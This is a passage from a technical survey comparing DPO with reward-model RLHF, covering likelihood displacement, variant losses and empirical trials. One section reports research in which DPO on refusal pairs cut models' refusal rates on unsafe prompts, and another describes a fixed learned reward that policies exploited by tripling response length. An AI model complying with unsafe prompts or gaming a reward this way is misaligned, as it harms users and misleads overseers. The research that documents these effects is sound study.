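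Training on a single pair can lower the chosen response's probability only if responses share weights. If every response has its own adjustable score, a small training step raises the chosen response's score by some amount k and lowers the rejected response's score by k. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by about k(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)), which is positive.

The earlier policy's scores depend on one feature, worth 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If β = 1 and B wins every comparison with A, training raises the weight on that feature, which raises B's score relative to A's but raises C's twice as much. The loss falls throughout training, but B's probability rises only from 0.30 to 0.32 before falling once C is more probable than A. When the implicit rewards give B odds of 10 to 1 over A, B has a probability of 0.13 and C has 0.85.

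A fall in the chosen response's probability can be correct. At β = 0.5, the target policy π\* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65. B's probability is lower than under the reference policy, even though people prefer B to A, because C is better than both.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses can also be unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO must lower this probability. If the chosen responses are distributed like samples from the reference policy, the average log-ratio of the new policy to the reference policy on them is minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. But this is true of every training method that changes the policy, so it isn't evidence that DPO has gone wrong.

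### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism arises in multi-token responses. The chosen and rejected texts soon diverge, after which the model predicts their tokens in different contexts. In the rejected text's contexts, training only lowers the probability of the rejected tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces what it calls the squeezing effect to this kind of update, gradient ascent on the loss of an unwanted output.

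Suppose the next token in such a context is "the" with probability 0.90, "a" with 0.09 and the rejected token with 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores lowers the rejected token's score by 0.99 and raises each other token's score by its own probability. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The probability of "a" falls by about half, although no label marked it as rejected, while that of "the" rises. Because contexts share weights, the update can also change probabilities in similar contexts, including those of the chosen response.

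*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that preference learning requires pushing rejected responses down, and that this does harm mainly when they are already very improbable. Pushing them down further then teaches the policy little about preferences but still moves probability elsewhere. The method therefore weakens the rejected response's gradient only when that response is already very improbable.

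### Training on "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

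| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah" and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "sure" |

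Razin and colleagues trace the result to the vectors the model uses to score tokens. Conflicting examples and response length can't explain it, because there is only one prompt and each response is one token. Training moves the model's internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

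For longer responses, they derive a score for how strongly a pair should cause displacement. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher value means more similar responses. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

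In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from an already fairly safe model and labelled refusals as better. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a reward model to choose the better one. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

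In this experiment, compliance is the uncompared response C. A label on two refusals doesn't show whether people prefer refusing to complying, and training moved probability toward compliance instead of refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

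### Do rejected responses dominate the loss?

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the chosen response's falling probability to the rejected response's greater influence on the DPO loss. The loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a change in the lower probability has a larger effect than an equal change in the higher one. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. With one-sided labels, training can push the loss towards zero by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely.

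The sensitivity argument depends on measuring changes in probability, but training a network changes the scores from which probabilities are computed. If each response's score could be adjusted independently, DPO would raise the chosen response's score as much as it lowered the rejected one's, and the chosen response would gain probability. Unequal sensitivity therefore can't explain why chosen responses lose probability without the shared weights that Razin and colleagues analyse.

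Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

The mixture never falls below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. For a dataset with one labelled pair, the only minimiser provably gives the chosen response a probability of 1. If every training step lowers the loss, the chosen response's probability also provably stays at or above (1 − λ) times its starting value. This unique optimum does not depend on β, and it depends on the reference policy only in that the rejected response must have a positive reference probability.

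On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, BDPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

### IPO and near-certain preferences

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses the infinite gaps that one-sided labels produce. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective:

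$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here μ is the distribution that supplies the compared responses, Ψ is an increasing function and τ has the same role as β. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum is π\*. But with the log-odds, raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and because the log-odds have no upper limit, a preference of 100% outweighs any penalty.

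IPO uses the probability itself as Ψ, so a response's reward is its win rate against μ and can't exceed 1. The loss on labelled pairs is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one is always preferred. DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 1 for every τ. IPO gives it 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

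Azar and colleagues prove that if μ, the reference policy and the learned policy have the same support, the population loss has exactly one local minimum, which is also the global minimum. The loss is quadratic in the policy's scores and flat in only one direction, adding the same number to every score, which doesn't change the policy. They show in an appendix that without the same support, IPO has the same coverage gap as DPO. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

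Even with full coverage, IPO's optimum differs from π\*. In the running example, with both responses in each pair drawn from the reference policy, the optimum is (0.44, 0.31, 0.24) at τ = 1. At τ = 0.22 it matches π\* to two decimal places, because win rates are nearly proportional to rewards when the gaps between rewards are modest. A developer who doesn't know the true rewards can't calculate which τ gives this match.

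The fixed target has another odd effect, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* points out. IPO aims for the same gap between the two responses in every labelled pair. If B beats A and C beats B, once each, it puts C two target gaps above A. Adding a label in which C beats A shrinks this distance to four thirds of the target gap, even though the label supports the same ranking.

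### Distilling an explicit reward

When a dataset has one label per pair and no repeated responses, an unrestricted policy reaches the lowest DPO loss by giving rejected responses zero probability and chosen responses any positive probability, as the distillation work also proves. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text outside the dataset.

A simple model shows how training might drive a chosen response's probability towards zero. The policy draws each word independently from the same distribution, and we train it to prefer "very good answer" to "very bad answer". The words "very" and "answer" cancel, so training only raises "good" and lowers "bad". The probability of the chosen phrase rises briefly and then falls towards zero, while the probability of "good good good" approaches one.

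The proposed remedy first fits a reward model r, then trains the policy to match its reward gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r(x,y_1)+\hat r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

The distribution ρ can supply unlabelled pairs because the reward model scores them. If ρ gives every pair of responses some probability, the reference policy gives every response some probability and r is the true reward, the policy that minimises the loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective. Of the losses in this section, this one has the strongest case for reaching π\*, but that case depends on r. When labellers compare only A and B, distillation sets C's probability using the reward model's untested estimate of C's reward.

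A pessimistic variant allows for errors in the reward model. It trains several reward models, uses whichever best matches the policy on each batch, and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference. In a summarisation test, the researchers varied how often the training labels favoured the longer summary, from 20% to 80% of pairs. When the labels favoured it in at most half the pairs, the distilled methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. The gains were small on unbiased dialogue data, where the ensemble beat the starting model 65.8% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Distillation seems to help mostly when the labels contain a misleading pattern, which is a different problem from having too many minimisers.

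### One equation for two probabilities

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes displacement to an underdetermined problem. Fitting a pair exactly fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, which gives one equation with two unknowns.

Their method, also known as C2-DPO, supplies a second equation. For some increasing or decreasing function φ,

$$\varphi(\pi(y_w))+\varphi(\pi(y_l))=\varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w))+\varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)).$$

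The constraint preserves the pair's total probability when φ(p) = p, and the product of the two probabilities when φ(p) = log p. Asadi and colleagues prove that if the policy also fits the pair exactly, any such constraint makes the chosen response gain probability and the rejected one lose it.

That guarantee can't extend to overlapping pairs. In the running example, applying the constraint to all three pairs fixes the sums for A and B, B and C, and A and C. These sums determine every probability, so only the reference policy satisfies all three constraints. In practice, the method adds a squared penalty for breaking the constraint, with a weight of 0.0002 in the main experiments. The theorem does not cover this version.

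The logarithmic version beat DPO when Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model on UltraFeedback. They also observed that the best performance usually came from raising the probability of some unseen answers. This fits the case at β = 0.5, where π\* takes probability from B and gives it to C, so a rule that chosen responses must gain probability would exclude π\*.

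### Restoring the missing regulariser

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* rewrites DPO's population loss, up to a constant, as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)))\big)\Big].$$

Here s(y) is the response's win rate minus one half, and 𝓑(p) is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. The first term rewards good responses individually. The second term pulls every pair towards even odds. It uses no labels, so it can include responses that nobody has judged.

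PRO cannot sum over all possible responses, so it merges the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". The probability of this hyper response is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no compute to calculate. The version for pairwise labels amounts to DPO with artificial ties between the hyper response and each labelled response. A parameter η sets how much weight the labelled responses get.

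The original work proves that an optimum exists if the regulariser is strong enough. Uniqueness for the pairwise version then follows from Ford's condition, because a tie puts arrows in both directions, which connects every labelled response to every other. The optimum determines the total probability of the unlabelled responses, but not the probability of each one.

When Pythia-6.9B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's responses grew sharply longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed stable. On UltraFeedback, with the best β for each method, the pairwise version of PRO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO. It also scored 29.0 on IFEval, compared with DPO's 19.2, though DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions.

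### Three criteria for a loss

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, approach the problem by listing what a good loss should do:

- **Preservation.** It should leave the policy alone on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal, while improving it on others.
- **Interpolation.** As the weight on the reference policy goes from its lowest value to its highest, the optimum should move smoothly from the ideal policy to the reference policy.
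- **Constraints.** Its justification should not depend on a derivation that fails once the network or the training procedure limits the policy.

Hu and colleagues call a policy "ideal" if its probabilities are proportional to e^r, as in the energy-based model. In the running example, the ideal policy is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). They prove that no loss in a broad family containing DPO and IPO meets the first two criteria. For example, DPO's optimum approaches a policy that always answers C as β shrinks.

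They propose a loss called TYPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The second term, the KL term, needs samples only from the fixed reference policy. It also makes the minimiser unique for every dataset if the reference policy gives every response some probability and the policy can take any form. This is because the first term is convex in the policy's scores, and the KL term is strictly convex apart from a constant added to every score. This uniqueness result is stronger than IPO's because it needs no coverage.

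But TYPO is designed for a different target. If the reference policy were already (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), preservation would require training to leave it unchanged, while the KL-regularised objective at β = 1 would raise C's probability to 16/21. DPO's failure to meet the preservation criterion is therefore not evidence that it misses π\*, and Hu and colleagues disagree with DPO's objective. In their three-response simulation, TYPO reached the ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the best response.

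### A single policy or the target policy?

To compare the repairs, suppose again that labellers compare only A and B, that B wins two thirds of the time, and that β = 1 where a loss uses it. Each policy below minimises the population loss of its method, with the constraint imposed exactly for C-3DPO:

| Method | Probabilities of A, B and C | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy π\* | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.64 |
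| DPO | C can have any share below 1 | At most 0.64 |
| IPO | C can have any share below 1 | Depends on C's share |
| Distillation, if the reward model scores C the same as B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.59 |
| C-3DPO with φ(p) = log p | 0.35, 0.42, 0.22 | 0.55 |
| TYPO, λ = 1 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.20 | 0.53 |
| PRO, η = 0.5 | 0.43, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.52 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.46, 0.54, 0 | 0.10 |

C-3DPO, TYPO and PRO leave C close to its reference probability of 0.20. They replace the missing comparisons with a default, which is sensible for irrelevant text but too cautious for C. PRO's artificial ties also halve the learned gap between B and A. BDPO also has a single optimum, but it moves all of C's probability to the labelled responses and does much worse than the reference policy, whose value is 0.49. Like IPO, two other modifications of DPO do not determine C's probability: EPA's weak negatives and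 the margin in constrained preference optimisation.

If labellers compare all three pairs often enough, DPO returns π\*, and most repairs move the optimum away from it. For example, TYPO with a very small λ gives (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). Distillation still returns π\* if its reward model has learned the true reward gaps.

### Does ordinary training already choose well?

Developers usually stop training well before the minimum, so the set of minimisers may matter less than the policy that the network and optimiser actually reach. Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a partial remedy for overfitting. They also suggest that two-stage RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

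The one-feature policy is the best case for this reply. Training on one-sided labels would eventually push C's probability to 1, but stopping when B's implicit reward exceeds A's by ln 2 gives exactly π\*. We could find that stopping point using held-out labels in which B beats A two thirds of the time, but, as before, we could not use them to tell whether C was dangerous.

Early stopping also applies the same stopping point to every pair. The distillation work's word-by-word model predicts that the chosen response loses probability fastest when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs leaves pairs with less similar responses underfitted.

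Hu and colleagues argue that stopping after one pass limits the policy much as a small network does, so DPO and RLHF with the true reward can again have different optima. In a simulation, they added the same weight penalty to both methods, and the distance between the two policies grew with the penalty. Early stopping may well give a good policy, but the derivation of DPO no longer explains why.

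Another option is to keep DPO's loss and change the optimiser. This changes only which low-loss policy training finds. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply. Its remedy is based on sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

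The refusal experiments are the clearest evidence against using ordinary DPO by default. In these experiments, training a model with ordinary DPO on its own responses made it comply with unsafe prompts more often. Held-out comparisons between two refusals might not have revealed the problem, because the gap between chosen and rejected responses can widen while both become less likely. Sampling new responses and counting the refusals would have revealed it.

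## Trials of DPO against reward-model training

Developers mostly want to know which method produces the better model. A trial shows this for particular training runs, while the four positions concern the optimum of a training loss. One model may win because the two methods have different optima, but it may also win because it had more informative data, its developers tuned it better, or the judge preferred its style.

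### What a win rate can show

In the running example, if labellers compare all three pairs and training is exact, two-stage RLHF at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, while DPO at β = 0.5 gives 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65. A judge with the labellers' preferences would favour DPO's response 56% of the time, even though the two methods have the same optimum when they use the same β. The win rate also ignores the KL penalty, and on the β = 1 objective the DPO policy scores lower, at 0.51 against 0.64. To test the methods rather than the choice of β, a trial has to compare them over a range of β or at equal KL divergence, and few trials do either.

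The methods also differ in what they learn from. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a way to improve a policy using an explicit reward model, cautions that comparing such a method with DPO does not give both methods the same information. It argues that a fairer comparison is with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. That is the right control for comparing two ways of using a reward model, but to test whether a reward model is worth training at all, both methods should start from the same labelled pairs. Even then, two-stage RLHF also uses fresh responses from the policy, and sometimes extra prompts.

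### Sentiment, summaries and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues ran the first trials. Their sentiment test was one of the few to measure the objective itself, which trades reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. The researchers made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how strongly each kept the policy close to the reference, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

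PPO must have fallen short of its optimum in that last result, because π\* by definition has the highest true reward available at its own KL divergence. The test therefore shows that PPO was hard to run well, but it does not settle whether the two optima agree. Also, because the labels always favoured the text with the higher score, DPO's good results came from policies it passed through in training, not from a minimum of its loss.

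For summarisation, both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. PPO's win rate could fall to the level of the base GPT-J at high temperatures, while DPO's varied much less with temperature. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

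In a direct comparison, the winner depended on the judge:

| Judge | Share preferring DPO's summary to PPO's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54% |
| Human raters | 58% |

One clause in the judge's instructions was enough to change which method won. Rafailov and colleagues adopted the second prompt because GPT-4 otherwise preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, a sensible choice that the human raters' judgments support.

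The dialogue trial had no working PPO model. The researchers tried a publicly available one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. As a rough stand-in, they sampled 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO did as well or better. This stand-in is weak, though, because picking the best of 128 samples can make a response at most 128 times as probable as it was under the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning has no such limit.

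Together, these trials support the first position's practical claim that a developer can drop the reward model without losing quality. They provide little evidence about missing comparisons or cyclic preferences, because they did not vary either.

### When PPO is tuned properly

A year later, Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO had lost only because researchers ran it badly. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they added three techniques one at a time to a standard version of PPO. The table gives the share of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts:

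| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Standard PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + rescaled estimates of each response's advantage | 38.1% |
| + much larger batches | 42.3% |
| + a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

Iterative DPO repeatedly samples new responses from the current model, labels them and trains on them. A researcher who tested only standard PPO would have concluded that DPO was far better. The first two techniques change only how well PPO optimises its objective. The third also changes the objective, because the penalty no longer refers to a fixed π_ref, so the optimal policy is no longer π\*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, therefore describes the advantage of reward-model RLHF over DPO as conditional on careful tuning.

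In the programming trials, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 for any other, rather than a score from a learned reward model. On CodeContests, a harder set, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, up from 15.2% before training. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code. These results favour reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, but they don't show that fitting a reward model to comparisons helps.

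In the trial on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant responses, GPT-4 preferred the response of the PPO-trained Llama 2 7B model 42% of the time and that of the DPO-trained model 30% of the time, with 28% ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of comparisons. In the earlier summarisation test, human raters had preferred DPO 58% of the time.

Iterative DPO is a useful intermediate case because it used a reward model to label the policy's own responses. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, gave DPO an average score of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. On this measure, training on fresh responses with reward-model labels closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. The improvement was much smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses, with PPO still beating iterative DPO in 56% of the comparisons without a tie.

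In SafeRLHF, the preferred response in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. PPO made 99.5% of responses safe and scored 1.69 for helpfulness, measured relative to a published model. DPO reached 95.8% and −2.86. Xu and colleagues report identical figures for a DPO model trained without the pairs in which both responses were safe, which were the only pairs labelled for helpfulness. With those pairs included, DPO's helpfulness rose to 2.46, above PPO's, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. No version of DPO matched PPO on both measures, although the main comparison understates how helpful DPO could be.

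Extra fine-tuning on safe responses from the same dataset also improved DPO, raising its safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8% before any filtering. This fits the position that comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined, because the labels constrain a policy more when its responses resemble those in the data.

Zeng and colleagues, who include Stefano Ermon, one of DPO's inventors, go further, writing that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent and that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in training. They rely on the theorem by Xu and colleagues, whose claim of extra DPO solutions requires a reference probability of exactly zero, and on their own win rates of 42% and 30%, given above. One trial of a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 shows that well-tuned PPO can beat offline DPO, but it can't establish that reinforcement learning is necessary.

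### The same labels on five datasets

The most careful of the early comparisons is by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and gave both methods the same labelled pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO used a reward model fitted to them and prompts from the same dataset. The scores average six kinds of ability across 11 benchmarks, and the starting model scored 56.8:

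| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, so the choice of data made more than ten times as much difference as the choice of method.

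The average differences between PPO and DPO are more consistent across datasets for some abilities than for others. In coding, PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. Its 2.3-point average advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer on average. DPO also averaged 2.5 points higher on truthfulness, mostly because of the Nectar results. In mathematics and reasoning, the PPO models were far more likely to work step by step without being shown how, and Ivison and colleagues suggest this partly explains their advantage.

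Better reward models did little to widen PPO's lead, which suggests that the lead doesn't come from the reward model. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised its score on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, from 61.0 to 73.6. It also nearly doubled the gain from using it to pick the best of 16 responses. But the PPO policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, led to a slightly worse policy than the weakest one.

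Unlike DPO, PPO can also train on prompts without labelled responses. Training on mathematics prompts from GSM with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM from 46% to 62%. The extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. A broader mixture slightly lowered the overall score, and the weaker reward models did badly on prompts unlike those in their training data.

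These results count against the strongest practical version of the first position, that the reward model is redundant. They fit the position that limited models make the methods' results differ, but they don't isolate the cause, because PPO differed from DPO in its use of a reward model, fresh responses and a different optimiser. Swamy and colleagues separated these factors better by using the DPO loss for both the online and offline methods, and the online method still performed better.

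### Explicit and implicit rewards on reworded responses

Swamy and colleagues, among others, found that DPO's implicit reward ranks new responses less accurately than a reward model trained from the same network on the same pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters and using three random seeds. They then tested the rewards on three sets of responses:

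- **Ordinary test responses from UltraFeedback.** The explicit reward was usually more accurate.
- **The same responses, paraphrased or translated.** The explicit reward was again usually more accurate.
- **Two mathematics datasets and one of code.** The implicit reward did about as well or better.

The researchers counted how often each kind of reward was more accurate, treating differences of up to one percentage point as ties. These counts show which kind was usually more accurate, but not by how much.

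Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens in a response. An explicit reward model turns the whole text into a vector h, which partly represents its meaning, and scores it as ⟨u, h⟩. Suppose the vectors stay fixed and training changes only u. After a small step on one labelled pair, the reward of any other response y changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(x,y),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

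If the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", "Sure" gains reward as long as its vector resembles that of "Yes" more than that of "No".

Now suppose that the policy's hidden vector for the prompt also stays fixed, and training changes only the vector that scores each token. A step on the same pair raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The scores of "Sure" and "Never" don't change, so their implicit rewards remain equal and don't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result, that implicit rewards fail on unseen tokens while explicit ones succeed if the hidden vectors are well organised. Real training changes all the weights, so an implicit reward generalises to new wording, but often less well than an explicit one.

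Like the uncompared response C, the paraphrase appears in none of the labelled comparisons, so its reward depends on the design of the network. The result therefore supports the position that many policies are consistent with the same comparisons. It also gives a reason why the two methods might produce different policies, even if both networks could express the true reward.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues conflicts with a simple version of the explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour, that rewards are easier to learn because judging is easier than writing. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and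 the explicit reward 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward never generated a correct route.

A policy can provably score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so correct responses that start with a total probability of 10⁻³⁰ remain practically impossible to sample.

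So a policy can learn to judge without learning to write, and the difficulty of writing can't by itself explain a less accurate implicit reward. However, the route experiment doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' argument about policies. They also measured the quality of the summaries each method wrote, and the policy in the route experiment fails completely when judged by what it writes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that policies that classified pairs more accurately did not write better responses.

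### A reversal between Qwen and Gemma

In July 2026, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, published a comparison in which the winner depended on the model. They used HH-RLHF prompts and trained Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model with the original instruction-tuned model of the same family. The win rates leave out ties:

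| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning, DPO did better than training on the "direct reward" for Qwen and much worse for Gemma. That reward came from prompting a larger Gemma model, not from a model fitted to comparisons. The larger model rated each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the reward was the average of the two scores. Instead of HH-RLHF's human choices, DPO used responses from GPT-5.1 as the chosen ones and saved responses from Qwen as the rejected ones, even when the model in training was Gemma. The two methods therefore had different information and no common target policy.

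Most of the reversal is explained by how far each method moved its starting model. DPO changed the win rate by only three or four percentage points in all four cases, counting the original model as 50%. Direct-reward training ended between 68% and 76% regardless of the starting model. The fine-tuned Qwen model started at 79%, so the direct reward made it worse, while the fine-tuned Gemma model started at 50% and had much more room to improve. DPO's settings were also more conservative, with β = 0.5 and 250 training steps, compared with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and 1,250 steps for the direct reward.

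This comparison leaves all four positions untouched. It is useful as a warning that the starting model can decide which method appears better.

Wiliński and colleagues mainly study a third method, PARED, which shows a risk of explicit rewards. PARED learns to tell GPT-5.1's responses from the policy's own, using eight measured features such as helpfulness and length, and rewards the policy for resembling GPT-5.1. They first fitted this reward once and kept it fixed while training the fine-tuned Qwen model. Average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the reward favoured long responses, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. When they refitted the reward as the policy changed, length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. Standard two-stage RLHF carries the same kind of risk because it also optimises against a fixed reward.

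### How developers combine the methods

Open models released in 2025 still used DPO, usually as one stage among several. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, describes four of them:

| Model | Use of DPO |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (July 2025) | On worked-out reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | On worked-out reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | A length-normalised version on partly fresh responses, before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
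| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | Combined with a second offline loss, on data that a reward model had scored |

Recipes from 2026 go both ways: Limite 1B uses DPO, and Rufus-Air a reward model.

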